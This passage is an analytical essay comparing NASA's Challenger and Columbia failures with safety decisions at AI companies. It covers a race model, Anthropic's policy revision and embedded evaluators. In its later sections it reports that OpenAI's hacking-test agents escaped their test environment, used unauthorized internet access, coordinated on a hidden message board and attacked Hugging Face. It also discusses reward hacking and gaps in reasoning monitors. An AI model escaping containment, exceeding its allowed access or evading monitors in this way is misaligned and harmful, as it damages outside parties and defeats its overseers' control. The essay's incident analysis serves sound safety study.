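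Some criminologists call Challenger a crime. Michalowski and Kramer, in *State-Corporate Crime and Criminological Inquiry*, developed the idea of state-corporate crime from this case and from a fire at a chicken processing plant in North Carolina. They define it as "serious social harms that result from the interaction of political and economic organizations." Most of their examples break no criminal law, and some break no regulation either. They argue that powerful people influence which harms the law forbids, and that managers who demand faster production or lower costs can cause injuries without ordering any.

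Under this definition, Vaughan's finding that managers followed the rules doesn't clear anyone. But it also makes the word "crime" less informative, because the word can apply whether or not the managers knew of the danger. Apart from the label, the idea is close to Vaughan's account of how politicians and senior officials created the conditions for the tragedy.

McEntire (2024), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, tries to explain where such a culture comes from. He defines dysmemic pressure as a force that favors ideas and practices that help individuals but make the organization less able to adapt. He argues that NASA judged its program managers on how often they launched, so interpretations that allowed a launch spread, while those that would have stopped one did not. He calls the culture "the output of that selection, not its cause."

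Vaughan's account can accommodate much of this, since she also traces the culture to budgets and political promises. McEntire relies on her research for the Challenger case and adds no new evidence about it. He also moves between two explanations. One is that incentives could have determined which beliefs survived without anyone noticing, which would fit normalization of deviance. But he also says that Lund, when forced to choose, put his position inside the organization ahead of accuracy, which sounds like a calculation. McEntire predicts that reforms will fade if an organization changes its stated values but not its rewards, and this can be compared with NASA's later history.

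### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank and struck a wing. Foam had damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since the first flight in 1981. NASA had expected to replace damaged tiles after every mission, so it treated the foam as a maintenance problem. A few days after the accident, the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

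The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used much of Vaughan's theory. According to Vaughan, the board gave organizational causes as much weight as the physical cause and found the same pattern of mixed, weak and routine signals. It also held that the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters had set the accident in motion by straining budgets and schedules.

The board's agreement is not independent confirmation, because Vaughan worked on its research and writing staff. Her CV lists her as the author of chapter 8, which compares the two accidents. According to *NASA Cultures*, an introduction to essays in a NASA history book, the board gave social causes equal importance partly at her urging.

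The two cases also differed. Worried engineers had written a series of memos before Challenger, but Vaughan found no such series in the history of the foam. The board reported that an informal chain of command had operated outside NASA's rules, and that schedule pressure directly affected how managers handled the foam strike. Both findings are closer to the story of corner-cutting managers that Vaughan had rejected for Challenger.

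The Columbia accident is good evidence against blaming a few individuals. The managers responsible for the Challenger decisions had been transferred or had retired early, yet NASA again came to accept a dangerous flaw. But the accident doesn't help separate the effects of culture from those of incentives, because budget and schedule pressure had returned too. Vaughan and McEntire would both have expected trouble, and so would anyone who thinks that pressure turns ordinary managers into amoral calculators. Two accidents with the same vehicle at the same agency are also weak evidence about how often other organizations come to accept dangerous flaws.

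The problems NASA did stop for are more informative. Vaughan says the agency always halted flights to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. If she is right, managers accepted delay when they recognized a danger, which supports her claim about what they believed.

### Why penalties can fail

Vaughan's argument about punishment depends on that claim. In the earlier example, where a violation brought a gain of 10, a penalty above 1,000 could deter even a manager who put the chance of punishment at 0.01. But a manager who sees no violation puts that chance at zero, so no penalty would deter them.

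Punishing people for accidents rather than violations helps only a little. A manager who thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 will give up a gain of 10 to avoid a loss of more than 1,000. If the manager thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000, the loss has to exceed 1,000,000.

Vaughan adds that replacing a manager leaves the successor facing the same pressures. Fines can make things worse by taking money from an organization already short of it. She also cites a 1995 review by Grabosky, which found cases where a punitive approach had reduced compliance.

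Vaughan's argument applies only to people who do not know they are breaking a rule. She suggests that the price-fixers in Geis's study had also normalized their deviance, because collusion was common in their industry, but they knew it was illegal and could still fear prison. Regulators can also write rules that are hard to break unknowingly. An engineer may believe that a damaged seal is safe, but will probably know whether anyone filed a required report about it.

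Vaughan wants to change the conditions in which people make decisions. She proposes that regulators visit often, negotiate improvements and keep penalties mostly in reserve. Outsiders may notice what employees take for granted, although she admits that some employees would hide things more carefully. NASA's outside safety panel was independent, but it inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if engineers had classed it as serious. A regulator on site would therefore need access to the raw test results and enough expertise to question them.

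Vaughan would also have regulators require senior managers to match their goals to their resources, and hold them accountable for what their subordinates do even without a "smoking gun." After Challenger, NASA promised to match its goals to its resources. But it then had to support a new space station, its budget fell after an initial rise, and it cut safety staff again. The White House and Congress had caused much of the mismatch, and a regulator with power only over NASA could not have corrected it.

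To open up information, Vaughan borrows proposals from the legal scholar Christopher Stone, including putting public representatives on company boards, making better internal reporting a condition of legal settlements, and protecting whistleblowers. Such reforms can easily fall short, as NASA's did after Challenger. The agency created a new safety office at headquarters but did not give it direct authority over safety staff at the individual centers, who still depended on money from the programs they were checking. McEntire argues that an internal watchdog needs its own reporting line, staff whose careers do not depend on the people they assess, and a protected budget, and NASA's arrangement lacked at least the last of these.

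Vaughan considers punishment appropriate for holding people publicly responsible and making them compensate victims. She objects only that it leaves the causes of the harm in place. She also accepts that the environment people work in "can and does produce amoral calculation." An investigator therefore has to find out what managers believed before choosing a remedy, but few organizations leave records as full as NASA's.

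## Competition and missed warnings at AI companies

People who think AI companies knowingly sacrifice safety usually point to competition. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a mathematical model to work out how much safety several teams could give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI.

### A race in which everyone knows the odds

Each team in the model has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The variable e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

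Suppose that everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader protects its place by choosing

s = Δ / e

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses s = 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90 percent. If the lead stays at 0.3 but enmity falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 40 percent.

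Extra teams add to the danger because they tend to shrink the lead. With μ and e both equal to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Information about capability also adds to the danger. If two teams knew nobody's capability, including their own, each would choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50 percent. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than risk-taking. Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so these figures only illustrate how the model works.

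The leader in the first example knowingly accepts a 70 percent chance of losing everything it hoped to win. That makes it a calculator, but its motive need not be greed. It would take full precautions if e were 0, so it takes the risk because it dislikes the prospect of a rival winning. A developer that sincerely feared what a rival would do with powerful AI might behave the same way.

The model assumes that teams know the true value of s. Suppose a shortcut lowers s to 0.7, but the team believes s is still 0.99. Competition would still favor the shortcut, and the team would look like an amoral calculator to outsiders. Evidence that competition makes companies cut corners therefore cannot show whether they understand the risk.

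### Vaughan's explanation applied to AI

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are prone to the process Vaughan described. They compare Challenger with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and find four mechanisms that also operate in AI.

Rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, creates production pressure. Under that pressure, a safety test that might delay a release looks like an obstacle, and people who want caution have to prove their case. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a similar complaint about a new post from the company, which he thought leaned toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

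False assurance from success grows with each model that passes its tests and causes no disaster, making stricter standards harder to argue for. Structural secrecy arises because safety teams, product teams and leaders work apart, so a worrying result may never reach the people who approve a release. The fourth mechanism is weak independent oversight. AI companies mostly define and run their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did a lot of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

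Much of the support for these claims comes from other people's arguments. For the claim that the burden of proof has moved, Barkett and colleagues cite the race model, among other works, although it contains no data about any company and describes teams that know the odds. All three accidents they study ended in disaster, so these cases cannot show how often the same mechanisms lead to one. Barkett and colleagues accept this and write that "consistency is not proof." Departures of safety staff and revisions of safety policies are consistent with a drift into danger, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions.

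### Six weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later reviewed the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack. The table, based on OpenAI's technical report, shows what the company's staff noticed.

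| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | OpenAI later said that some early signs should have triggered an earlier response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
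| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared internal service, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| July 7 | Fixes were in place | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led investigators to the attack on Hugging Face, which had taken place on July 11–13 | OpenAI began stopping the tests and informed Hugging Face |

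The response in early July closely resembles the sequence Vaughan found at NASA. Staff discovered unexpected damage, identified a local cause, fixed it and went back to work. They handled the outage as a security breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that nobody yet understood that the message board meant agents were cooperating when they were supposed to work in isolation. It adds that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know the board existed. Other responders had identified it on June 27. This is a clear example of structural secrecy, because information the company already had did not reach the leaders handling the outage.

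Cheating by agents was also a familiar problem. OpenAI uses the term "reward hacking" for a model earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and says it had patched the vast majority of the cases it had seen. The behavior seen in late May might have looked like another case of reward hacking. But NASA came to accept seal damage over years and 24 flights, whereas OpenAI restarted testing only six weeks after the behavior was seen. That left little time for people to gradually accept this particular behavior, and a poor handover between teams could explain the failure about as well.

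OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. On June 27 the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on continuing, which is where Vaughan and Allinson both thought it should have been on the night before the Challenger launch.

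Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. METR's review mainly covered July 7 to 13, and its agreed scope excluded the events in May and OpenAI's investigation process. The review is good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides little evidence of why people let the tests continue.

### The warning to executives

On September 29, 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* described emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the incident, that they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

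*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese retelling of the story, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also said it needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development.

Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, wrote in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that a "greedy company" had made a bad choice. He predicted that the story would be the first exhibit in any lawsuit and saw in it "shades of the Ford Pinto scandal."

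The reported emails are better evidence of a knowing trade-off than the Pinto memo, which Ford wrote for a regulator. In the emails, OpenAI executives with the power to act on a warning about their own tests responded by discussing the schedule. But an executive who thought a breach very unlikely could have written the same reply.

With Challenger, the possible loss was so large that a knowing trade-off was hard to believe. That argument is weaker for OpenAI. The company did suffer a major setback, since it paused some training, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. But executives who expected nothing worse than a contained leak might have knowingly accepted that risk. The pause resembles NASA's decisions to stop flying when it recognized a clear threat, but OpenAI paused after the attack had become public, when continuing would also have hurt the company.

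Other accounts from inside the company can support either explanation. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that the company's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures," and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. If he is right, executives may have knowingly accepted failures in general while badly misjudging how large the next one would be.

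Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces staff concerns about security to before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, although OpenAI disputes the criticism, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). Managers who hear such warnings for years without a disaster may stop taking them seriously or keep deciding that growth matters more. 杨 adds that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their systems escaped from tests and attacked outside computers, so one unusually greedy management is less likely to be the whole explanation.

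Vaughan's account better explains the conduct of the June and July responders, while the executives' reported answer looks more like calculation. Both explanations could be right, since the two groups may have known different things. To determine what the executives believed, an investigator would need the full emails with their dates and some record of how likely the executives thought a breach was. The investigator would also need to know whether the employees had warned of agents attacking outsiders or of something narrower. For the responders, the missing facts are whom the late-May team told, why on-call staff thought the June test could continue, and whether a release date influenced them.

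### Trying a test on Anthropic's policy

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or drifting before a disaster happens. AI companies publish their safety policies, so researchers can compare revisions with events. They expect a company that is learning to revise its policy after new safety information and to make its thresholds more precise or stricter. If the company is drifting, they expect revisions to follow competitive events, with looser language and more room to respond to rivals.

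Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if a model's abilities outran the required safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that general promise and separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development, mainly for when Anthropic had a significant lead. It also added public safety goals and regular risk reports.

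Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

The proposed test gives a mixed result. The trouble with thresholds counts as new safety information, and the regular reports make the policy stricter in one respect. But the weaker promise to pause and the concern about rivals are what Barkett and colleagues would expect from drift. A single revision also cannot show a trend, and a company can choose which reasons to publish.

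A more basic problem is that the test can distinguish drift from learning but not from calculation. A calculating company would also loosen its policy when rivals advanced. Anthropic argued for the change in public, so this is a poor example of a standard slipping before anyone consciously weighed the options. It looks more like the race model, in which a developer can be cautious only if it has a large lead. If Anthropic's stated reasons are sincere, it made the trade-off knowingly, but calling it amoral would be unfair.

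### Evaluators inside the companies

Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted something close to the frequent inspections that Vaughan had recommended. In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

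An evaluator with that kind of access might have heard about the message board in June and asked why the test was still running. That is an advantage over NASA's outside safety panel, which visited infrequently. But Vaughan wanted regulators who kept penalties in reserve. These evaluators have no legal penalties, and they work there because the companies agreed to it.

Redactions can matter even when the evaluator can publish. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers, so readers had to rely largely on METR's judgment. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information. METR reported that, apart from redactions it had marked, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

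METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators whose access does not depend on a developer's cooperation, and METR's admission is a good argument for that.

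Evaluators also depend on employees. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's claim that the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and did not link the firings to METR or the incident. The former employees wrote that their colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators may hear less from staff, whatever the reason for the firings.

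METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would help them explain why a model misbehaved. To find out whether managers knew the risk, they would also need emails, meeting notes and interviews, as Vaughan had for NASA.

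### How AI companies differ from NASA

Vaughan could compare what NASA's managers did with the agency's written rules. AI companies write many of their own safety standards and can revise them, as Anthropic did. Barkett and colleagues point out that a practice that would violate a mature standard can instead become the standard. Without an agreed baseline, a company's departures are hard to identify.

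The failures are also harder to interpret. A Thiokol engineer could measure how much of an O-ring had burned away. METR's reviewers had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and to analyze them they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In one way the transcripts were better evidence than a damaged ring, because some agents had written that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized. But nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during the tests, so those remarks raised no alarm at the time.

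AI companies also employ many people who study catastrophic risks and discuss them in public. Barkett and colleagues accept that this weakens their comparison, but argue that awareness does not prevent drift if incentives and reporting lines stay the same. Executives who have warned about advanced AI can hardly say later that they never considered the danger. But they may still believe a particular test is safe, just as NASA's managers knew spaceflight could kill and still expected the seals to hold.
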